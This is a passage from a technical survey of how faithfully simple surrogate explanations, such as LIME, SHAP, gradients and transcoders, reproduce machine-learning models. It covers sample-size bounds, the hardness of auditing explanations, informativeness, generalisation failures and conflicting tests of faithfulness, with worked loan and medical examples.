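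The result concerns exact answers in the worst case, so R can still be estimated. For k = 5 and σ = 1, at least 21% of random samples fall in A, and averaging over those gives a usable estimate of R for any one explanation. Searching for the best explanation is harder, because each candidate has its own set A. The fidelity error is easier to minimise because it is an average over the same samples for every candidate.

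Their first algorithm finds the best sparse surrogate for a sample with an exact solver. With all coefficients between −1 and 1, the fidelity error on the sample is within ε of the true one, for every allowed surrogate at once, with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (k + 1)⁴/(4ε²) × ( 16 ln(2n) + ln(2/δ) )

For k = 5, n = 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.9 million samples. Raising n to 10,000 increases the number only to 5.3 million, and σ does not affect it. But the bound on the relevance error includes ε multiplied by (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ, which is 0.48 at σ = 1. Reducing this term to 0.01 would take 6.6 billion samples with n = 100.

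Koriche and colleagues call these constants conservative, and they used 5,000 samples in their experiments. A held-out test also needs far fewer samples than these constants imply. By Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than 15,000 fresh samples are enough to check one finished surrogate with the same k, ε and δ, even if its squared gaps are as large as these limits on the coefficients allow.

The exact solver can take exponential time. The second algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, is faster. It repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error, then moves to the nearest surrogate that has at most k non-zero coefficients and is exact at x. Its guarantee is much weaker, however. In the same example, the guarantee requires at least 640 million samples at σ = 1 and 5.2 billion at σ = 3, because samples provide little information about the effects of features that rarely change. The guarantee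 also multiplies the best achievable fidelity error by 1 + 81k cosh²(σ/2), which is 516 for k = 5 and σ = 1. Combined with the factor of 4.8, this makes the bound on the relevance error exceed 1 unless some surrogate has a fidelity error below 0.0004. In practice, the two algorithms have nearly identical errors, which is better evidence for the fast one than its guarantee.

### Testing real inputs with neighbouring explanations

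LIME can draw new variants as needed. Other methods, such as MAPLE, fit all their explanations to one fixed dataset, giving more weight to points near each explained input. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, ask how well such explanations predict f on new data.

They start from neighbourhood fidelity, here averaged over the explained inputs. With x drawn from the data, x′ drawn from near x, and g_x the surrogate built at x, it is

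NF = average of ( f(x′) − g_x(x′) )²

Their mirrored version swaps the input explained and the input tested:

MNF = average of ( f(x) − g_x′(x) )²

For a loan model, NF tests the explanation of a real application on altered copies of it, while MNF tests the explanations of the altered copies on the real application. The difference matters if the alterations are unrealistic. Suppose again that features 1 and 2 of the running example always occur together. At radius 1, NF tests the surrogate for (1, 1, 1) on (1, −1, 1), a combination that never occurs. MNF tests only on real combinations, although some of the surrogates it uses were built for unreal ones. Li and colleagues argue that MNF may suit users who want to know how f behaves on its actual task.

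For a fixed f and a dataset of m points, they prove that, with high probability,

MNF on new data ≤ MNF on the dataset + O( ρ × R × ln m )

Here R is the Rademacher complexity of the readable class, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels, and typically falls as 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they are all the same and √m if they are separate. In a simple case where each neighbourhood covers a share q of the data, ρ is 1/√q, so ρ × R shrinks as 1/√(qm). The number of data points in one neighbourhood, qm, therefore limits the guarantee, however large the whole dataset is. With 10,000 points and neighbourhoods that each cover 1%, this number is 100.

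In experiments with neural networks on several regression datasets, ρ grew only as about m^0.2 at some neighbourhood widths, without a sharp rise in MNF. The extra term then falls as m^(−0.3), ignoring the logarithm, so halving it takes about ten times as much data, compared with four times if ρ stayed constant. Li and colleagues also fitted explanations on one half of their test data and scored them on the other. Narrowing the neighbourhood always lowered the error on the half used for fitting, so scoring on that half alone would always have favoured the narrowest neighbourhood. Over some ranges of width, however, narrowing raised the error on the other half.

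The theorem bounds only the average error over explained inputs, so an individual explanation can still be poor. It also requires f and the neighbourhoods to come from separate data. For images, neighbourhoods of a practical size barely overlap, so the bound becomes trivial. A companion theorem uses the same terms to bound the error of f on new data, and its guarantee is stronger when simple local functions fit f well over wide neighbourhoods.

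### Auditing without queries

The estimates so far require querying f. A rejected job applicant usually cannot do this, and the company providing the explanation may have reasons to make its model look fair. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who receives only a random set of data points, the model's decision on each, and the explanation of each decision. Each explanation consists of a region around the data point and a simple classifier meant to match f in that region.

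The local loss of an explanation is the share of the data in its region on which the simple classifier and f disagree. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. The crucial quantity is the locality λ, the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region contains.

An auditing procedure needs at least roughly on the order of 1/λ data points to estimate the error reliably for explanations with locality λ. With fewer, there are always a model and a set of such explanations on which its estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3. Testing an explanation requires other data points in its region, and of N points, only about λN fall in the smallest region. Combining weak evidence from many regions does not remove this requirement, because the proof of this bound constructs models for which a handful of points in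 a region gives no information about which model produced them.

A matching procedure shows that larger regions make auditing possible. It splits the data in half and uses the second half to test the explanations of the first half. The number of points it needs also grows as 1/λ.

λ can be very small in high dimensions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres in n dimensions, where f returns one class on the middle sphere and the other class on the inner and outer ones. At a point on the outer sphere, any explanation made of a ball and a linear classifier either is wrong on at least 1/6 of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−n) of all the data. For n = 20, that is less than one point in a billion. With tolerances of 0.01, the constants in their proof imply that an auditor can fail with 84,000 data points when λ is this small. For n = 50,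 an auditor can fail with about 10¹⁸ data points.

The spheres are an artificial example, and the paper argues that real explanations are equally local but does not measure this. The lower bound also assumes that at every point at least one feature varies continuously, so it does not cover inputs that are strings of +1 and −1. SHAP falls outside the framework because it specifies neither a region nor a local classifier. The theorem concerns the worst case, though that is a reasonable standard when the auditor does not trust the company.

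Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access, perhaps to the model's full specification or its training data, but leave open exactly what kind. Judging by the earlier sample sizes, queries alone would probably help a great deal, because an auditor who can generate suitable inputs inside a region no longer has to wait for data points to fall there. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 queries are enough to estimate one explanation's local loss to within 0.05, and 738 randomly chosen explanations are enough to estimate the share with a given property to the same precision. Making 738 queries for each of 738 explanations would take roughly 545,000 queries, however small λ is.

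An auditor with query access can also look for the region where an explanation stays accurate. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, search for the largest cube around an input within which its explanation meets a chosen fidelity threshold with high probability. Users could then reuse the explanation for other inputs in the cube.

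## Does a low error mean that the explanation is right?

A low interpretation error shows that f and g return similar outputs on the inputs to which μ gives the most weight. Users of explanations often want to know more, such as what kind of model they are dealing with, which features it is most sensitive to, what drives house prices or medical costs, or how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

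### Does it narrow down the model?

An explanation can be perfectly accurate and tell its reader nothing new. Günther and colleagues mention one that repeats the model's output at the explained input. Treated as a constant surrogate, it has zero error at that input, but the reader already knew the output.

Their definition of an informative explanation excludes such cases. It starts from the set of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. Learning the output f(x₀) lets the reader discard every function with a different output at x₀, which leaves a set F_predict. The explanation lets the reader also discard every function that would have a different explanation at x₀, which leaves a smaller set F_explain. The explanation is informative if

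Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

where Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, here the average quality of the best match that a function in the set can achieve to random labels on n random inputs.

Discarding a few functions from a class is not enough to reduce how well the class can fit random labels. A decision tree has a gradient of zero except where it splits, so learning that the gradient at x₀ is zero excludes only the trees that split exactly at x₀. The remaining trees fit random labels as well as before.

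Whether a gradient is informative depends on what the reader already knows about f. If f must be linear, its output and gradient at one point determine it completely. But if f can differ from a linear function by up to ε, however small, in any differentiable way, the gradient is uninformative. This is because we can change the function that best fits the random labels only in a tiny region around x₀, so that its gradient at x₀ matches the explanation. The region can be small enough to miss all n sampled inputs, so the fit stays the same. The gradient is informative again if the reader knows that the slopes of f are limited in size and can't change too quickly.

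Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative if f could be a decision tree of any depth. This result is more surprising, because SHAP replaces features with values from across the data and so depends on f over a much larger region. But with 20 features, its weights provide only 20 equations for 1,048,575 unknown averages. When features vary continuously, the weights depend only on f's overall average and its values at inputs that share an exact feature value with x₀. A random sample almost never contains such inputs, so a deep tree can use tiny leaves to fit the sample and still produce the required weights. The same holds if f is a sum of one-feature functions built from deep trees, even though SHAP then recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

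Strings of kept and removed features are a milder case, because there are finitely many of them. A related theorem shows that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid, provided n is large enough. For 20 features with two values each, the theorem requires n to be at least 1,048,575.

One remedy is to assume that f is simple, since SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. Another is to attach a guarantee that covers a region. A gradient given with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius is informative in some cases where the gradient alone is not. A rule such as "income at least 65,000" is informative even for trees of unlimited depth if the model gives every input that satisfies the rule the same class as x₀.

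Reporting an error over a neighbourhood is close to this second remedy, but an average gives a weaker guarantee. Günther and colleagues prove that a rule that allows any exceptions is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. Their argument also applies to interpretation error when the inputs vary continuously. A tree could differ from g at all n sampled inputs, but only within leaves so small that the average error barely changes. A small upper bound on the largest gap would be informative, and so would an error of exactly zero.

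This standard is stricter than many users need. Rₙ is calculated by choosing the function after drawing the sample, so the exceptions can be placed exactly on the sampled inputs. For a user, the model is already fixed when new cases arrive, so a rule that fails on 1% of the inputs it covers has a 99% chance of being right on a random one of them. The definition measures how far an explanation narrows down the possible models, which matters most to someone who has to exclude bad ones. Günther and colleagues therefore direct their conclusion at audits and regulation, for which they consider current local explanations unsuitable unless the developer also vouches for a simple model or a stable explanation.

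### Does it give the model's sensitivities?

Two functions can have nearly equal outputs and very different slopes. Take

f(x) = 2x + 0.01 sin(10000x) and g(x) = 2x

The outputs of f and g differ by at most 0.01, so the interpretation error is at most 0.01 for every p and every μ. But the slope of f is 2 + 100 cos(10000x), which varies between −98 and 102, while the slope of g is always 2. Making the wave smaller and proportionally faster lowers the error further but leaves the slopes just as far apart.

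Inferring a low error from similar slopes is safer than the reverse. If f and g agree at x₀ and their slopes never differ by more than δ, their outputs at a distance r from x₀ differ by at most δr.

To draw conclusions about slopes from outputs, we need a limit on how fast the slopes can change. Suppose that the slope of f − g is s at some point and changes by at most β per unit of distance. Moving s/β in each direction from that point changes f − g by at least s²/β in total. If the gap never exceeds ε, the total change is at most 2ε, and so

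s ≤ √(2βε)

For ε = 0.01 and β = 1, the slopes differ by at most 0.14. For the wave above, β is a million and the bound is 141. The actual difference is 100, so the bound holds but is useless in practice. The bound also requires the largest gap, not just the average, and we cannot verify the largest gap from samples.

Which slope is right depends on the size of the change the user cares about. If x rises by 0.1, f rises by between 0.18 and 0.22, so the surrogate's slope of 2 gives a good estimate. For a change of 0.00001 from x = 0, the true slope of about 102 gives a better one. SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes of f over noisy copies of the input, returns 2 for almost any noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.001.

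*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measures what such smoothing removes in image classifiers. The paper treats SmoothGrad and similar methods as taking the gradient of a smoothed surrogate instead of the network itself. For each gradient image, it calculates the expected frequency, which is high when the image is grainy and low when it varies gradually. The "explanation gap" is the difference in expected frequency between the network's gradient image and the surrogate's.

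They trace much of the grain to ReLU, a common building block of neural networks whose output has a sharp corner at zero. On three datasets, one of them at two resolutions, networks trained with a rounded version of ReLU had smoother gradients, and the grain increased as the corner became sharper. So the grain in a raw gradient is at least partly a real property of the network, and an explanation that removes the grain leaves that out. However, the gap compares only one summary number per image, so two gradient images that highlight different objects could have a gap of zero.

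A low error is more helpful when an explanation concerns removed features, because the effect of removing a feature is the difference between the outputs at two inputs and doesn't depend on slopes. If f and g differ by at most ε at both inputs, their effects for the removal differ by at most 2ε. The linear-part surrogate underestimates the effect of removing feature 2 from (1, 1, 1) by about half because its errors at the two inputs, 0.176 too high and 0.510 too low, add up.

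A surrogate can have a high R² on a model's outputs but a low R² on the effects of changing its input. Suppose a model's output has a standard deviation of 4 across prompts, and the effects of deleting a sentence have a standard deviation of 1. A surrogate with a p = 2 error of 1 has an R² of 0.94 on the outputs. If its errors before and after a deletion are independent, its typical error on the effect is about 1.4, which is larger than the typical effect.

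A similar pattern appears when one language model is used as a substitute for another. Researchers who cannot inspect a commercial model often study an open one and hope that the findings apply to both. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They compared the models' log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers) and the change in log-odds when they deleted a sentence. The median squared correlation between pairs of models was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the changes.

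The models' log-odds agree partly because the models agree on the answer. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, for example, the squared correlation was 0.66 overall, but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups formed by splitting the questions by correct answer. When both models answered correctly, they could agree more about the effects of deletions than about the log-odds.

Models with similar internals did not reliably have similar sensitivities either. Attention patterns, which show how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, had a median squared correlation of 0.90 between open models, but one model's attention barely predicted how deletions affected another. These scores are only indirect evidence about interpretation error, because the models were not fitted to each other and a squared correlation ignores differences in scale and constant offsets.

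### Does it describe the world?

A surrogate imitates the model, and the model may be wrong about the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, compares three models on the same prediction task: a neural network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, and a linear baseline fitted directly to the data. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate reproduced the network with an R² of 0.92. Their R² scores for the actual costs were:

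| Model | R² for actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear baseline | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

A line fitted directly to the data would have described medical costs better than the network's surrogate did.

The surrogate was likely to lose the network's advantage over the baseline, because the baseline is the linear function with the lowest squared error on the data used to fit it. No linear surrogate can beat it on that data, however faithful to the network it is. The size of the drop is harder to explain. The squared errors, as shares of the variance of the costs, are 0.13 for the network, 0.22 for the baseline and 0.33 for the surrogate. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the same inputs, the difference of 0.11 between their errors would be the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. That correction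 would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is implausible. Differences between the data used for fitting and for testing probably account for some of the drop.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, leaving out the areas with the lowest and the highest 10% of incomes. The surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle-income areas, but 0.086 smaller in the highest-income areas. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about the same in both groups, with an R² of roughly 0.65, but the network's own error rose from 0.519 to 0.927 in the highest-income areas. Fidelity alone therefore doesn't show whether the surrogate or the network predicts prices more accurately.

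For an auditor, none of this is a fault in the surrogate, because a surrogate that predicted repayments better than the lending model would be a worse guide to the model's decisions. Eshbaugh likewise accepts that high fidelity is informative about a model's behaviour. The mistake is to read the surrogate's coefficients as facts about illness or housing.

### Does it hold on other inputs?

The no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that an unreadable model and its surrogate differ noticeably in some neighbourhood, but that neighbourhood might not matter in practice. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023) found large differences between models and their simplified versions on test sets that a researcher might well care about.

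Friedman and colleagues trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the right closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets. The sequences used 20 kinds of bracket, nested at most ten deep. To find the matching opening bracket, the network compares vectors of 32 numbers called keys and queries. The researchers simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most, or by replacing each vector with the centre of a cluster. Then they ran the simplified network and counted how often its predictions matched the original's.

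On new sentences whose nesting patterns had appeared in training, the simplified network needed only four directions to agree with the original nearly 100% of the time. On unseen patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. At nesting depths of 11 and 12, beyond anything in training, a simplified network with eight directions failed in cases where the original succeeded. The simplified vectors seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions that matter only for harder sentences.

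Another simplification made the network attend to a single earlier bracket instead of spreading its attention over several. The simplified network was faithful to the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Predictions of the original's performance on deeper nesting based on the simplified network would therefore have been slightly too high.

Simplified versions of larger networks trained to complete Java code agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but no less often on Java functions with deeper nesting. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one component that seems to copy such words reduced agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Friedman and colleagues point out that their networks were small and that they simplified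 only one part at a time.

Each test set defines a new measure μ for the interpretation error. Training gave no weight to sentences more than ten levels deep, so agreement on the training data does not bound the error on those sentences. A model can also behave differently on real inputs than on the artificial ones that explanation methods sample, and auditors who cannot query it may be unable to tell.

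### Replacing the parts of a language model

Newer work applies the same idea inside large language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity at one point as a sum of a few features, which researchers then try to interpret. A transcoder replaces one layer by predicting the layer's output from its input, also using only a few features at a time. Both are surrogates for part of the model, trained to minimise squared error on ordinary text.

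*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example of a transcoder that reaches a low error but works differently from the layer it replaces. The layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list. One list, which starts with 1, 1, 1 and continues with zeros, makes up 5% of the training data. The layer treats this list like any other, but the transcoder learns a special feature for it, because training penalizes the use of many features and the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three.

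The difference appears near the repeated list. Suppose the special feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places if it is positive. For the input 1, 1, 1 it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If the first number falls to 0.5, the true output is 0.5, 1, 1, but the feature gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5.

Olah proposes penalising differences in slope as well as in output. In the toy model, this removed the special feature but left others slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and expects that the slopes should not match perfectly in real models.

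An explanation may match a model's outputs without revealing how the model computes them. As Olah notes, different sorting algorithms can return the same sorted list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a case in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true computation is known. Cross-layer transcoders, which can write to several later layers, replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that matched the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls this the proxy fidelity problem and adds that a mechanism missing from the surrogate may still exist in the model.

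A low error on each part of a model doesn't guarantee a low error on the whole. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with replacements built from the model's own neurons. The transcoders' error on the layer's output, measured by 1 − R², fell between the errors of two neuron-based versions. But when the replacements ran inside the full model, transcoders changed its predictions more than any neuron-based version did.

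*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains geometrically why sparse autoencoders and transcoders get worse on new kinds of text. A model's internal activity lies mostly in a limited number of directions, and these explainers learn the directions that matter in their training data. Those directions can rotate when the text changes, for example to another language.

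Suppose that activity in two dimensions has an average square of 4 along one direction and 1 across it, and that the explainer can represent only the first direction, so it loses 1. If new text rotates the activity by 30 degrees, the explainer loses 4 × sin²30° + 1 × cos²30° = 1.75. Any single direction would lose at least 1, and the avoidable 0.75 comes from the misalignment. Lim and colleagues split the loss in the same way in any number of dimensions, much as the truthful gap splits the squared error of a surrogate. They prove upper and lower bounds on the avoidable part, both proportional to the square of the misalignment.

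Their repair realigns the explainer using a sample of activity from the new text. In their tests, it did at least as well as retraining the explainer on that text. Because it needs the sample, it can't protect against an unforeseen change.

However, some evidence suggests that explanations can hold on inputs unlike those they were derived from. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, found that features learned from text alone also responded sensibly to images, though it calls the observation very preliminary. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many models on synthetic tasks and found that attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones. This worked even when the model did not use those patterns directly to compute its answer, so an explanation can be wrong about the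 mechanism and still predict behaviour on new inputs.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes failures on new data to training data that do not determine which features should carry over. The practical response is to test on other data, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, recommends shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. For a surrogate, that means reporting the error under a second measure, chosen to distinguish the explanation from its most likely rivals.

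### Would other tests of faithfulness agree?

Often, the explanation that scores best on one test would not score best on another. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features for which a different explanation scores best on each of three popular tests. The output is 20 when all four features are present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. In this example, infidelity tests only these single removals, comprehensiveness removes the two highest-ranked features, and sufficiency removes the other two.

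| Weights in the explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation predicts the model's output exactly whenever a single feature is removed. If features 3 and 4 are both removed, however, its weights give an output of 17, while the model returns 1. A wider neighbourhood would have revealed this error, so the conflict comes partly from the choice of inputs.

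Shanklin and colleagues describe any such test by three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. They rewrite eight published tests in this form. Some check whether the weights predict changes in output, some check whether disturbing the important features changes the output, and others check whether the important features are enough to preserve it. Interpretation error also fits this form, with μ for the inputs, the gap |f − g| for the judgement, and an average that depends on p for the combination.

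They conclude that the tests disagree mainly because an explanation doesn't specify what it claims. A list of weights could be a set of predictions, a ranking, or a selection of the top few features. Each reading calls for a different test, so it is a mistake to look for a single correct one. Their argument covers only tests that compare a model's outputs, and they acknowledge that someone could instead define faithfulness by the model's internal computation.

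Shanklin and colleagues use as a case study the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this choice, but their example uses an applicant with a favourable profile.

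It is harder to decide how to treat interactions between factors. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but add nothing separately. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give each of the interacting factors 2, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either one of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

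Each set of weights can be treated as a surrogate that predicts how far the score falls when factors are corrected. The Shapley weights of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 predict that correcting the credit use lowers the score by 2, but it actually falls by 4. Weights of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 predict the effect of each individual correction exactly. However, they predict a fall of 8 if the applicant corrects both halves of the pair, while the Shapley weights correctly predict a fall of 4. Which surrogate has the lower error depends on whether μ puts more mass on single or joint corrections, so μ should be chosen to suit the purpose of the notice. Naming factors by their individual effects does not always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing.

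Shanklin and colleagues advise evaluators to publish the three choices with reasons based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. For interpretation error, this means justifying μ, p and the rule that turns a list of weights into a surrogate.

### Predicting outputs on a stated set of inputs

If the user wants to predict the model's outputs, interpretation error needs no further justification. Suppose the doctor in the insulin example wants to predict the system's recommended doses, and μ gives each combination of test signals its frequency in the clinic. The error at p = 1 is then the average number of units by which the doctor's predictions are off. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether the surrogate shares the system's slopes or internal mechanism.

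One objection is that anyone who can measure the error can query the model directly, and so doesn't need the explanation's predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) accepts that this applies to its own test, which scores explanations of language models by how well they predict the effect of changing a prompt. It defends the test as a proxy for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model privately suspects that it is being evaluated. The test is useful as a proxy only to the extent that the two kinds of question overlap.

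Surrogates can be defended more directly, because the person who uses an explanation is often not the person who measures its error. The doctor may have no way to query the system about hypothetical patients, and even with access would find it hard to take in many separate answers. A model with 20 binary features has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a linear surrogate summarises the outputs for all of them in 21 numbers. The interpretation error measures how much accuracy this summary loses on the patients who matter to the doctor.
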